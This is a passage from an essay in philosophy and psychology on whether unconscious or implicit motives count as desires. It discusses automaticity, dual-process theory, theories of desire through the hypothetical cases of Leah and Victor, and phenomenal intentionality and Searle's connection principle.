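"Implicit" can describe a measure or the state it measures, and using an implicit measure does not show that the state is implicit. A doctor can measure a fever without asking the patient how she feels, but she may still feel hot.

A better test is to ask people to predict their scores. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues did this for attitudes, asking people to predict their results on timed sorting tasks about five social groups before they did the tasks. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though the results agreed only weakly with the same people's answers to ordinary questions about their attitudes. So people can know a good deal about how they will score on an indirect test even when their scores correlate weakly with their answers to a questionnaire.

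Researchers could use the same method with picture stories by explaining the three motives and asking people to predict which will appear most often in their stories. A correct prediction would be evidence that they know something about their implicit motives. A wrong one would be harder to interpret, because someone can know what she wants without knowing what she tends to write about.

Bassler and colleagues found a hint that people have some access to what the stories measure. They showed people pictures of pleasant things connected with each motive, such as two children holding hands or a championship trophy, and asked how positive they had felt while looking. Among the 119 people they analysed, those who wrote more about affiliation reported more pleasure at the pictures of affiliation, with a correlation of 0.33. Their combined self-descriptions on three questionnaires correlated with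 the stories at only 0.23. The correlation between pleasure and stories was 0.20 for achievement and −0.06 for power, so the link did not hold for every motive. It was also not very specific, because people with high affiliation scores enjoyed the pictures of achievement more too. But for both affiliation and achievement, people's reports of what they had just consciously felt agreed with the stories better than any other measure of the same motive.

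## Automaticity as several separate features

Psychologists often call primed goals "automatic", and readers tend to take this to mean "unconscious". This reading rests on a view common in the 1970s, that a mental process is either automatic or controlled. An automatic process starts without the person intending it, runs without her noticing, takes hardly any attention, and continues even if she tries to stop it. A controlled process has none of these features. If this view is right, a researcher needs to test for only one of the features, because the others will be present too.

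Bargh (1994), in *The four horsemen of automaticity*, divided automaticity into four features: lack of awareness, lack of intention, efficiency and lack of control. A process can have some of these without the others. Earlier psychologists had used "automatic" in different senses. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, notes that some theorists emphasised efficiency and others lack of control, and advises anyone who calls a process automatic to specify which features they mean.

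### How to test for each feature

To test for awareness, a researcher can ask a person about the process, or have her guess something she could get right only if she were aware of it. The researcher has to decide what the person is supposed to be unaware of. Moors treats a process as a transition from an input to an output, and calls it unconscious if the person is not conscious of the input, the output or the transition. A process can very easily meet this definition. Someone who adds 7 and 5 is conscious of both numbers and of the answer, but probably not of how she got from one to the other. By the same standard, Bargh's students were influenced unconsciously if they read "succeed" and knew they were trying hard, but didn't connect the two.

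To test whether a process is intentional, researchers check whether it starts when the person has no goal of starting it. The most convincing tests give the person a reason not to start it. For example, people are slower to name the colour of blue ink when it spells the word "red", because they read the word even though reading it interferes with the task. They are conscious of the word, so their reading is unintended but not unconscious.

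A process is efficient if it needs little attention. The usual test is to give people a second task, such as remembering a long number, and see whether the process continues as before.

To test for control, a researcher can ask people to prevent or stop the process. Moors says that people control a process in this sense if they have a goal of stopping it and that goal causes it to stop. If the process continues, that shows a lack of control only if they were trying to stop it. Moors counts intention as another kind of control, in which people's goal of doing something causes them to do it.

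Skilled driving has only some of these features. An experienced driver can change gear while arguing about politics, so her driving is efficient. But she got into the car because she wanted to go to work, she knows she is driving, and she can pull over when she likes.

A single movement can be partly intended. *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay* gives the example of braking at a yellow light. The driver is conscious of braking, and she does it because of an intention she formed earlier, but she doesn't reflect before her foot moves. Something similar may happen to students who read achievement words. If a student decided in September to do her best at everything, the word "succeed" might make her try harder in November without forming a new intention, but she may have been aware of her goal all along.

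### Testing the features separately

In 2006, Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer proposed that psychologists should define each feature of automaticity independently of the others, test for it separately, and ask to what degree a process has it. Efficiency is a matter of degree, since a process can need a little attention or a lot. Control can also be partial, as when someone turns a laugh into a cough. Moors reports that researchers disagree about whether awareness also comes in degrees.

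On this approach, the question of whether driving is automatic may have no good answer. We can say instead that a learner who swerves whenever her instructor speaks is driving less efficiently than someone who only slows down a little when spoken to. This leaves open whether either of them is aware of what she is doing.

Moors reviews experiments to see whether the features occur separately, since defining them separately doesn't show that they do. Height and weight have separate definitions, but tall people tend to weigh more. A single case of control without awareness, for example, would show that control doesn't require awareness, but no number of experiments could show that it always does.

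Some of the experiments she describes suggest that people can control the effects of things they cannot see. Verwijmeren and colleagues found in 2013 that warning people about subliminal advertising weakened its effect on their later choices. In studies by van Gaal and colleagues, a hidden cue that meant "stop" made people stop or respond more slowly. Other experiments suggest that the effects of hidden stimuli depend on how much attention people have available, so a process can be unconscious without being fully efficient.

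These results depend on people not having consciously seen the stimuli, which is hard to establish, as Shanks's work on awareness tests shows. But even one sound result would show either that awareness and control do not always go together or that awareness and efficiency do not.

Bargh's own theory of goals requires that a process can have some features of automaticity without the others. Suppose the word "achieve" gives a student an unconscious goal of doing well, and this goal makes her return to a puzzle after an interruption. On Moors's definition, she returns to the puzzle intentionally, because her goal causes her to do it. But she didn't intend to acquire the goal. So if unconscious goals exist, people can pursue them in a controlled way, which the old division between automatic and controlled processes doesn't allow.

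Moors suggests that one process can occur with or without awareness. People form a better mental representation of a stimulus when it is longer or more intense, or when they pay more attention to it, and more of one factor can make up for less of another. A good enough representation can influence them, and a still better one becomes conscious. On this account, a coin shown for 17 milliseconds and one shown for 100 could affect effort through the same process, though people see only the second. It is less clear how to apply this to desires, because an experimenter can't present a desire for a set length of time.

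### Are there two types of process?

Many psychologists still divide mental processes into two types. Güss and Powell (2026) call this view, dual-process theory, one of the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. It distinguishes fast, intuitive and effortless thinking, often called Type 1, from slow, deliberate and effortful thinking, called Type 2. Psychologists often add that Type 1 processes are unconscious, unintentional and uncontrollable, and that Type 2 processes are conscious, intentional and controllable.

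Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, argued that psychologists should abandon this division into two types. A process can have or lack each of Bargh's four features, which gives sixteen possible combinations, but the division allows for only two. Melnikoff and Bargh said that nobody had shown that the features correlate, and that there were good reasons to think they don't. They also considered the features incoherent. Moors's account of consciousness suggests one way this could be true. If a person is conscious of the input and the output but not of the transition between them, we could call the process conscious or unconscious, depending on which part we mean.

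The claim that the features don't correlate at all is probably too strong, since there could be a correlation that nobody has shown. Moors argues against a perfect match between the features, but she concludes that attention influences what people are conscious of. Processes that get more attention should therefore be conscious more often, which would produce some correlation between efficiency and lack of awareness.

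Defenders of the two-type view replied that Melnikoff and Bargh had criticized a version of it that its defenders don't hold. Evans and Stanovich (2013) had already complained that critics treat all dual-process theories alike. They define a Type 1 process by its autonomy, meaning that it runs whenever the right stimulus occurs, without needing high-level control. Such processes tend to be fast but don't have to be. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2018), including Evans and Stanovich, said that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that divides processes in two, and that other features need not divide them the same way.

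Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a theory has to make predictions, and that calling a process autonomous predicts nothing if autonomy is unrelated to speed, effort, awareness or anything else. They also quoted several passages in which their critics seemed to assume the correlations they claimed not to need. For example, Bago and De Neys wrote in 2017 that Type 1 processing is fast and autonomous and "operates unconsciously".

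The quotations are a fair criticism of careless writing, though Bago and De Neys were examining one of the theory's assumptions and may just have been describing the standard view. The argument about predictions is weaker, because Pennycook and colleagues said only that the theory doesn't require the features to occur together, not that they never do. Evans and Stanovich could still hold that autonomous processes are usually fast, which is a claim we could test.

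Even on this moderate view, we can't infer one feature from another in a particular case. Suppose that psychologists listed 100 processes, of which 50 are unintended and 50 are outside awareness, and found a correlation of 0.4 between the two features. Then 35 of the 50 unintended processes would be outside awareness, and the person would be aware of the other 15. A psychologist who assumed that every unintended process was unconscious would be wrong about 30 per cent of them. So whichever side is right about dual-process theory, showing that someone didn't intend to pursue a goal doesn't show that she was unaware of it.

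### What the studies tested

The table applies the four tests to the main kinds of evidence in the previous sections. "Shown" means the results support the feature reasonably well. "Not shown" means relevant results exist but leave other explanations open. "Not tested" means none of the studies in question included a suitable test.

| | Lack of awareness | Lack of intention | Efficiency | Lack of control |
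|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible goal primes | Not shown | Not shown | Not tested | Not tested |
| Masked coins | Shown for the coin's value; not shown for the goal | Shown for the extra effort | Not tested | Not shown |
| Unfelt drug doses | Not shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Picture-story motives | Not shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The experiments with visible primes come closer to showing lack of intention than lack of awareness, since nobody told the students to compete or achieve. But the students may have decided while reading that they would try to do well, and independent researchers have had trouble replicating the effect.

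In Bargh's intercom experiment, many students ignored the signal to stop. This doesn't establish that they lacked control, because they may have had no wish to stop. To test for a lack of control, the experimenter would have to give students a good reason to stop, such as a payment, and see whether they still carried on.

The masked coins provide the clearest evidence of an unintended effect, but people were squeezing for money on purpose, so only the small adjustment of their effort to the coin's value was unintended. Zedelius and colleagues' shaky result for coins that students knew they couldn't win comes closest to a test of control, but nobody had asked the students to resist the coin's influence.

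In the morphine study, the volunteers' lack of awareness is in doubt because they may have had a slight feeling that the questionnaire didn't detect. Nothing in the study suggests that they pressed the lever unintentionally, since 3,000 presses would be hard to make by accident. They could probably have stopped, as they did with the placebo, but the researchers didn't ask them to try while they were earning morphine.

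The evidence that people are unaware of the motives in their picture stories is mostly that story scores correlate weakly with questionnaire scores, which could have other causes. Researchers could test the other features by asking people to keep a motive out of their stories, or to remember a long number while they write.

None of these studies tested efficiency in this way. Mastropasqua and Turatto found that people stopped learning from masked arrows when a flash drew their attention elsewhere. But as Moors points out, where people direct their attention is partly independent of how much they have available. The flash changed where they directed it, so the experiment doesn't show how much attention the learning needed. If anything, the result suggests that learning from masked cues depends on attention more than the word "automatic" implies.

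### From "unintended" to "unconscious"

Despite these gaps, psychologists have often inferred a lack of awareness from a lack of intention alone. Bargh and Chartrand, in *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being*, argue that people's ability to exercise conscious, intentional control is quite limited, and conclude that most of moment-to-moment mental life must happen "through nonconscious means". This doesn't follow, since someone who laughs at a joke usually hasn't decided to laugh but is still conscious of the joke, of being amused and of laughing.

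*Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions* makes a similar inference about achievement words. It says people are typically unaware of how such words influence them, and concludes that they have "no conscious awareness of the process" that starts and regulates their behaviour. But a student can fail to notice the words' influence and still know what she is trying to do.

The terminology makes it easy to mistake evidence that a process is unintentional for evidence that it occurs without awareness. In their 1996 article, Bargh, Chen and Burrows write "unintentional or automatic" as if the two words were equivalent, which is harmless if readers take "automatic" to mean only "unintentional". A few lines later, however, they describe attitudes that become active without "conscious intention or awareness", and say this happens "preconsciously".

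Bargh had separated the features two years earlier, and the argument he later made with Melnikoff gives another reason to keep them apart. If lack of intention doesn't predict lack of awareness, then every study in which a goal starts without a decision needs a separate test of whether the person knew she had that goal. For Ruth, this means asking her about winning while she is still at her desk, rather than whether the chart influenced her.

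## Whether unconscious goals count as desires

Suppose the disputed findings are sound. Leah, a student, reads "succeed" and "strive" in a word puzzle. She then works harder on later puzzles than she would have otherwise and returns to them after an interruption, but says she had no particular wish to do well. Victor, the deputy head of a school, makes up stories about pictures in a test of motives. His stories are full of people who persuade and impress one another, and he scores very high for power. He says that power doesn't interest him and that he took the job because nobody else would.

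Something is affecting what Leah and Victor do. Whether it is a desire depends on what desires are, and philosophers have at least four theories about that.

### Four theories of desire

On the most widely held theory, desires are dispositions to act. Michael Smith defends a version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which people desire something if they are disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, the theory would imply that someone who tends to stutter wants to stutter.

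The dispositional theory may still count too many states as desires. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who tries to turn on any switched-off radio he sees. He isn't hoping to hear music, news or anything else. He is disposed to turn radios on, but it seems wrong to say that he wants them on, because he sees no point in it.

Smithies thinks this man lacks a desire because the thought of turning on radios gives him no pleasure. On Smithies's theory, to desire something is to feel pleasure when you imagine it or displeasure when you imagine its absence, or to be disposed to have such feelings. The feeling is an occurrent desire, and the disposition is a standing one. This theory allows for desires that could never lead to action. Galen Strawson, who also ties desire to pleasure, imagines intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground and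 cannot act, but care a great deal about the weather. If the thought of sunshine pleases them, they want it to be sunny.

Timothy Schroeder argued in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells an example from a later book by Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly. Juan, a novice dancer, steps back as his partner steps forward, and the partner smiles. If the smile causes a signal in Juan's brain that makes him more likely to repeat the step, he desires the smile or something it stands for, such as approval. Desires usually affect what people do and feel, but on this theory they don't have to.

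Pober thinks desires depend on the rewards the brain predicts, not on those it registers when they arrive. In his example, Marge finds the thought of frogs' legs disgusting, tries them out of politeness and loves them. On the original theory, she seems to have wanted them all along, since her brain was ready to treat them as a reward. On Pober's, she starts to want them when her brain starts to expect a reward from them.

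According to T. M. Scanlon in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), you desire something if the thought of it keeps occurring to you in a favourable light, so that your attention keeps going to what seem to be reasons for it. Copp and Sobel point out in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (2002) that this makes desires rather like beliefs, because something can seem to be a reason when it isn't one. Scanlon offers this account as only one way of having a desire, and it suits occurrent desires better than standing ones.

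### Does Leah want to do well?

If desires are dispositions to act, Leah wants to do well if she is disposed to do whatever she thinks will help. Going back to the puzzle fits this, but it is only one action. If she wants to do well, we would also expect her to change her method when she learns of a better one.

Lumer suggests how the participant might do better without wanting a high score. The achievement words may bring efficient ways of searching to mind, and she may use one simply because it occurred to her. This could explain why she found more words, but it explains less well why she returned to the puzzle after the interruption.

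On Schroeder's theory, she wants to do well if success would reinforce whatever led to it. If she does want this, she had the desire before she saw the puzzle, and the words only activated it. We can't tell from the priming experiments whether she had it, because they measured effort and persistence rather than learning. The mechanism Custers and Aarts proposed fits Pober's version better than Schroeder's, because it has a reward signal accompany the thought of the outcome, before the person has achieved anything.

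On Smithies's theory, by contrast, Leah has no occurrent desire to do well if she feels no pleasure at the thought of it, however hard she works. She may have a standing desire, but on this theory all occurrent desires are felt. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy blog, claims that pleasure can itself be unconscious, which would allow for unfelt occurrent desires. Its example is the reward signals that structures deep in the brain receive from the gut when someone eats sugar or fat. But Smithies takes pleasure to be a feeling, so he could accept that these signals exist but deny that they are pleasure.

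Part of this disagreement may be about the word "want". Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Leah might be disposed to try to do well without being genuinely attracted to doing well. Two people could then agree about everything going on in her, even if one says she has an unconscious desire and the other says she has none.

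On Scanlon's account, Leah has a desire if the thought of doing well keeps occurring to her and seems to give her reasons to continue. She would probably notice such thoughts, so her denying them would be surprising. If only the puzzle holds her attention, she doesn't meet his condition, though she might have another kind of desire. According to the encyclopedia, desires also direct attention to information. A football fan who wants her team to win will notice people talking about the game, whether or not what they say gives her a reason to want a win.

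### Does Victor want power?

The action theory may not count Victor as wanting influence if implicit motives affect mainly spontaneous behaviour, as McClelland thought. Victor volunteers to chair meetings and gives teachers advice they haven't asked for, and he knows that both give him influence, which suggests that he wants it. But suppose the school offers him the headship, which he knows would give him much more influence, and he turns it down without hesitation. Then he doesn't seem disposed to take *whatever* actions he believes will bring him influence.

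He may have a stronger desire, such as a wish to think of himself as modest. In that case, he might accept the headship if the governors begged him to fill in for a term. But if his implicit motive never affected any choice he thought about, it would be more like a temperament than a desire.

The reward theory fits Victor's case better, since implicit motives are supposed to grow out of rewarding experiences. If winning over a meeting makes Victor more likely to speak at the next one, influence may well be a reward for him. His denial makes no difference because, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder holds that desires are never themselves conscious. This makes unconscious desire very easy to establish. A man who says he badly wants a gin has an unconscious desire in this sense, even if he is conscious of its effects.

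The reviewer objects that Schroeder confuses what a person's body needs with what the person wants. His theory implies that a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants it only as a means to keep her blood sugar and the like at the right level. The reviewer is surely right that she wants the roll itself. Similarly, Victor's brain might treat signs of deference as rewards without this showing that he wants deference.

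On Smithies's theory, Victor has a standing desire for influence if he would enjoy imagining himself swaying a meeting. He may never have tried to imagine it, or shame might spoil the pleasure, as Smithies thinks depression can stop someone from enjoying what she wants. But a high power score on the stories may not be much evidence that he would enjoy the thought, since Bassler and colleagues did not find the link with pleasure in the case of power.

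To apply Scanlon's account, we need to know what attracts Victor to his own proposals. Suppose he keeps suggesting that teachers clear their room bookings with him. If he is drawn to the thought that they would have to ask him, he wants influence. If he thinks only about avoiding double bookings, then in Scanlon's sense he wants a better timetable, even if all his ideas for improving it put him in charge.

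### Does the state belong to the person?

Philosophers call a state "subpersonal" if it belongs to some mechanism in a person rather than to the person. When someone's temperature falls, she shivers, which helps to warm her up, but this doesn't show that she *wants* to be at 37 degrees. Leah's primed goal might similarly belong to a mechanism that produces effort when she reads certain words.

Bargh has defended a theory that encourages this interpretation. In *The Selfish Goal* (2014), he and Julie Huang propose that an active goal affects a person's thinking and behaviour in ways that promote only its own completion, which may not serve the person's overall interests. "Selfish" is a metaphor, as in "selfish gene". They argue that a person's actions are selected indirectly at the level of goals, though we see and understand them as the individual's actions.

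But a goal may be Leah's desire even if it doesn't serve her interests. People want many things that are bad for them, and a smoker's desire for a cigarette is still his own.

In *The conscious roots of selfless, unconscious goals*, Moskowitz and Balcetis (2014) reply to Huang and Bargh that unconscious goals come from conscious choices related to people's well-being. If Leah has spent years choosing to do well at school, that history is some reason to call her unconscious goal of doing well her own. But it can't be enough to make the goal a desire, since a pianist's finger movements also come from years of deliberate practice and aren't desires.

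Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, distinguishes several senses in which a state can belong to a person. In the broadest, everything that helps to explain her conscious life and behaviour belongs to her, including unconscious desires and even thoughts that neuroscientists produce by stimulating her brain. In the narrowest, only her conscious choices and the actions she knows she is performing belong to her. Scanlon thinks the narrowest sense leaves out too much. His example is a husband who considers his wife's feelings important but has to remind himself to think about them when he makes plans. His wife would reasonably prefer a husband who thought of them without a reminder, because what occurs to him spontaneously also reveals something about him.

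Scanlon concludes that we can judge a person for at least all the attitudes that are sensitive to her judgements about reasons. In a rational person, such an attitude tends to disappear when she decides there is no good reason for it. Shivering is different, because deciding that it's pointless doesn't stop it. Leah's goal would count as hers if it is the kind of state that such a decision could change, even if it doesn't change every time. Scanlon thinks that envy belongs to the person who feels it even if she disapproves of it and never acts on it.

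Unconscious motivation may not always belong to the whole person, since the hidden coins strengthened the grip of only one hand. Lumer also thinks that completely unconscious deliberation is primitive. It involves only comparing one course of action with doing nothing, in light of a single desired result. If Leah's goal worked like that, it would be much less connected with the rest of her mind than an ordinary desire.

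Lumer counts repressed motives as desires, but not the effects of primes. He imagines the head of a search committee who rejects the better candidate because he reminds her of her ex-husband, though she doesn't realize it. She exaggerates this man's faults and plays down the other candidate's. Her wish to keep such men away affects what she notices, how she argues and how she votes, so it is hard to dismiss as an isolated mechanism. Victor's motive is also hard to dismiss this way if it has similarly wide effects over many years.

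### Could they feel the desire without reporting it?

Another possibility is that Leah and Victor do experience their desires. Leah may have felt keen the whole time. On Block's distinction, she could have felt this without being able to report it or reason from it, like the talker with the drill. Or the feeling may have been available to her, but she was thinking about insects and colours and never reflected on it. Winkielman and Schooler would say she was conscious of the feeling but not meta-conscious of it.

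Victor may notice a feeling and misidentify it. When he speaks and the staffroom goes quiet, he feels a glow, which he takes to be satisfaction at being useful. *Pleasure and Desire* describes the feel of conscious pleasure as subtle and easy to miss, which makes mistakes like this more likely. On this interpretation, Victor feels his desire but is wrong about what he wants.

This seems to explain Victor better than it does Leah. If implicit motives grow out of pleasure, a man with a strong power motive should often feel something when he gets his way. The theory of primed goals doesn't require Leah to feel anything. Still, slight keenness during a ten-minute puzzle would be easy to overlook.

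### Evidence that could decide

Leah's "no" doesn't help us choose between these possibilities. She would say it if she had an unfelt desire, if a mechanism were producing the extra effort, or if she had felt keen without noticing. She would also say it if she had no such goal, or had one and didn't want to admit it.

A "yes" from Leah would not be much better evidence. Smithies discusses Krista Lawlor's view that people routinely infer what they want from inner promptings, such as images that come to mind. If Lawlor is right, Leah might work out from her behaviour that she must have wanted to do well. Smithies thinks people can know their desires more directly, by feeling pleasure at a thought. Even if Smithies is right, Leah might first feel that pleasure when the experimenter's question makes her imagine a high score.

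To find out whether Leah has a desire or only a mechanism that produces effort, researchers could change what counts as success. Half the students would get a point for every word they found, and the other half would lose points for words that didn't fit the theme. If achievement words made people search faster under the first rule and more carefully under the second, they would seem to produce a state directed at doing well, not just at finding words. The researchers could then tell some students that a computer fault had wiped their scores. If the extra effort disappeared, that would suggest the effort was sensitive to reasons. If it continued, the result would be less clear, since people sometimes go on wanting things they consider pointless.

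They could offer Victor a choice between two committees that take equal time and mention, among other details, that the head usually follows the advice of one of them. If he keeps choosing the committee with influence, even when they switch which one is described that way, influence is affecting his choices, whatever he says about it.

Finding out whether Leah feels anything is harder. One experiment could compare students who read achievement words, students who read neutral words, and students whom the experimenter openly told to do well. The experimenter would interrupt each student once, mid-puzzle, and ask how keen she felt at that moment. Suppose the students told to do well reported more keenness than the neutral group, which would show that the question could detect a difference. If the students who read achievement words worked just as hard as those told to do well, but reported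 feeling no keener than the neutral group, that would be good evidence that their extra motivation came without any feeling they could report.

It would not rule out a feeling they couldn't report. Researchers might look for one in heart rate or brain activity, but they would first have to learn which signs accompany keenness by studying people who say they feel it. Those people are motivated as well as keen, so the signs might come from the motivation rather than the feeling. If Leah showed the same signs while denying feeling anything, we still wouldn't know whether she had a feeling she couldn't report or no feeling at all.

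## Phenomenal intentionality and the content of unconscious desires

A desire is always for something, just as a belief is always about something. Philosophers call this feature of mental states intentionality, and what a state is for or about is its content. Some philosophers think that all content comes ultimately from phenomenal consciousness, a view known as the phenomenal intentionality theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Phenomenal Intentionality*, 2016). On this view, Ruth's experience of seeing the chart represents a chart simply because of what it is like to have that experience. A state that doesn't get its content from its own felt quality must get it at least partly from states that do.

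Philosophers call this second-hand content "derived". The word "fox", for example, refers to foxes only because people take it to. If nobody had ever understood the word, it would be a meaningless noise.

This makes unconscious desires puzzling. Victor, the deputy head with a very high power score, sincerely says that power doesn't interest him. Suppose he speaks up in meetings because of a motive he never feels. Even if this motive has everything else a desire needs, something has to make it a desire for *power*, and none of Victor's experiences does. *Unconscious Content* (2016) describes the problem as an incompatibility between the phenomenal intentionality theory and the claim that some unconscious states are genuinely about things.

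The problem is more serious for some versions of the theory than for others. A few philosophers, including David Pitt, hold that only experiences have content, so a state that is not an experience is about nothing. Most defenders allow other states to have derived content, so they must explain where Victor's motive gets it. Someone could also claim only that some states get their content from experience, in which case Victor's motive would be no problem because its content could come from somewhere else.

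### How experience could fix content

The main argument for the theory uses an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a collection of undetached rabbit parts. According to Horgan and Tienson (2002), when Ruth's daughter thinks that rabbits have tails, she is obviously thinking about rabbits and not about collections of undetached rabbit parts. They say that she can tell because thinking about rabbits is a different experience from thinking about collections of parts.

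It is surprisingly hard to find anything else that makes her thought about rabbits. Every rabbit that has ever caused her to think of rabbits was also a collection of undetached parts, and whenever she chased one she chased the other. The encyclopedia imagines a Martian who knows every physical fact about the Earth and still can't tell which of the two people are thinking about. The argument goes roughly like this:

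1. Ruth's daughter is thinking about rabbits and not about undetached rabbit parts.
2. The physical facts about her brain, her behaviour and her surroundings fit both equally well.
3. So something else makes her thought about rabbits.
4. Her experience can do this, because the two thoughts differ in what it is like to have them.

Saul Kripke had a similar example about arithmetic. An operation called "quus" gives the same answers as "plus" for numbers below 57, but gives 5 if either number is 57 or more. If a child has never added a number that large, all her sums so far fit both operations. We might say that she means "plus" because she would answer 70 if we asked her to add 60 and 10. But her answers can't rule out another operation that differs from "plus" only for numbers too large for her ever to add.

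Horgan and Tienson deny that thoughts about rabbits and rabbit parts feel different only because people hear different words in their heads. They argue that we often think without words. Someone working in a garage may reach for a tool in a cabinet while talking about philosophy, and there is something it is like to think that the tool is there. They also argue that the same words can come with different experiences. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be a complaint about relatives who visit or about having to visit them, and Horgan and Tienson say that hearing it one way is a different experience from hearing it the other way.

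They also argue that experience can be enough for content without contact with the outside world. Imagine a brain in a vat whose experiences have always been exactly like Ruth's. When Ruth sees a picture hanging crooked, the brain seems to see one too. Only Ruth's experience is accurate, but each experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of whoever is having it. So the two experiences share some content, even though the brain has never encountered a picture.

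Not everyone finds these differences when they examine their own minds. Robert Wilson reports thinking that George Bush was president with images of a televised speech in his head, then thinking it again a little later without such images. If he is right, the same thought can come with quite different experiences. That doesn't refute the theory, since several experiences might fix the same content, but it does suggest that introspection won't settle the matter. In *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, Bailey and Richards (2013) find inadequate reason to think that experience determines what people believe about the things they perceive, and they doubt that it determines the content of any other thoughts.

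The argument from rabbits also implies dualism about consciousness. If the physical facts don't determine what Ruth's daughter is thinking about, but her experience does, then the physical facts don't determine what her experience is like. Anyone who thinks the mind is physical therefore has a reason to reject one of the two premises, probably the second.

More importantly for Victor, the argument starts from how sure we are about what we are consciously thinking, and nobody is sure in this way about an unfelt motive. There may or may not be a fact about whether Victor's motive is for power rather than for something that always accompanies power. So even if experience fixes the content of conscious thoughts, we would need a further argument to show that unfelt states have no content of their own.

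### Could Victor's motive be about nothing?

Some philosophers deny that unfelt states have content. Voltolini (2024), in *Being an Experience as the Mark of the Mental*, goes further and argues that a state is mental only if it is an experience. On this view, a belief or desire that someone isn't currently experiencing isn't a mental state, and neither are the unconscious processes that psychologists posit. Galen Strawson makes the narrower claim, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that to have a belief "is not to be in any contentful mental state" but only to be disposed to get into one.

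So when Ruth is in dreamless sleep, nothing in her is about her daughter's exams. She is only disposed to hope for good results when she wakes. The encyclopedia suggests that the dispute over sleeping people may be partly about words, because both sides agree that Ruth has this disposition.

More is at stake in Victor's case, because his motive is supposed to be active and may never lead to a conscious wish for power. If the motive has no content, something in his brain makes him speak up in meetings and offer advice, but it isn't a desire for power or anything else. Defenders of this view point out that it can still be fruitful for psychologists to treat it *as if* it were for power. They say they accept everything cognitive scientists know about how unconscious states work, and deny only that these states are really about anything.

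Suppose that Victor gets onto a committee, finds that the head ignores it, and starts having lunch with the head instead. The natural explanation is that he wanted influence and both were ways of getting it. Someone who says he only acted *as if* he wanted influence has to explain why such different actions led towards the same result. They could answer that a mechanism can be organised to bring about a result without representing it, as shivering is organised to keep people warm. This answer is reasonable, but the comparison with shivering gets weaker the more flexibly Victor pursues influence.

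A few philosophers, including Pitt and David Bourget, suggest instead that some unconscious states are experiences we aren't aware of having. If Victor has been feeling a wish for power all along, as Block's talker heard the drill before noticing it, the feeling can give the wish its content. But his desire would then be phenomenally conscious, so he would not be an example of someone with a desire he doesn't experience.

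### Searle's connection principle

John Searle thought that unconscious states could have content, but only through their connection with consciousness. His argument starts from the fact that people always represent things in some particular way, which he called "aspectual shape". Lois Lane wants to marry Superman and doesn't want to marry Clark Kent. Superman is Clark Kent, so the difference must lie in how she thinks of him. Searle argued that no facts about neurons or behaviour could determine how a person represents something, and that only consciousness could. He concluded that an unconscious desire has its particular content because it is a disposition to produce a conscious state with that content, a view he called the connection principle.

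This works well for Ruth's hopes for her daughter, which become conscious as soon as anyone mentions exams. It can also cover the repressed wishes Freud described. If Elisabeth's wish to marry her brother-in-law would have become conscious once her resistance weakened, she had the right disposition, even if something was blocking it.

Searle's view can still hold if Victor never consciously wishes for power, because a disposition can exist without ever showing itself. A glass that nobody drops is still fragile. But we know roughly what would break a glass, and Searle needs to say what would make Victor's wish conscious. Perhaps a year of therapy would, or losing his job to a rival. If only rebuilding his brain would do it, calling the wish "potentially conscious" seems to mean very little.

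According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued that no account of "potentially conscious" makes Searle's claim both plausible and a real challenge to cognitive science. If almost any change to a person counts, nearly every unconscious state qualifies, and the claim poses no problem for cognitive scientists. If only small changes count, the claim rules out states that they have good reason to believe in. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore also complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything else that would distinguish real content from fake. That is a little unfair to the argument from aspectual shape, but it identifies a weak step in it. Even if Searle has refuted every rival account he considered, there may be others.

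Even if we find the conscious thoughts that Victor is disposed to have, they may be the wrong ones. Christopher Peacocke has discussed the objection that a state which produces certain conscious thoughts isn't a belief unless the right behaviour goes with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says he isn't sexist and tends to have non-sexist thoughts, but who behaves in plainly sexist ways. We would naturally say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs. Similarly, when Victor thinks about power, he thinks that other people are welcome to it, but his behaviour in meetings seems a better guide to what his motive is for.

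Searle's view also has a problem with causation. If he is right that aspectual shape exists only in conscious states, Victor's motive has no aspectual shape of its own while it is unconscious, which is when it is supposed to make him speak. Prata, in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that Searle's view is therefore incompatible with unconscious mental causation. Searle could say that the neurons underlying the disposition cause Victor to speak, which is surely true. But then the fact that his motive is for power makes no difference to what he does, and that is what psychologists wanted the motive to explain.

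Searle intended the principle to rule out states that could never become conscious, such as the rules of grammar that some linguists think people follow unconsciously. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such states count as mental. A psychologist who says that Victor wants power has more reason to care than a linguist does, because "wants" is a mental word and she claims to have learned something about Victor as a person.

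### The ideal interpreter

Uriah Kriegel proposed an account in 2011 that doesn't require Victor ever to think about power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an unfelt state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. This hypothetical interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the facts about the world, including what everyone experiences, except the facts about derived content that she is supposed to settle. Her ascriptions are conscious and get their content from her own experience, so the content of Victor's motive ultimately comes from her experience rather than his.

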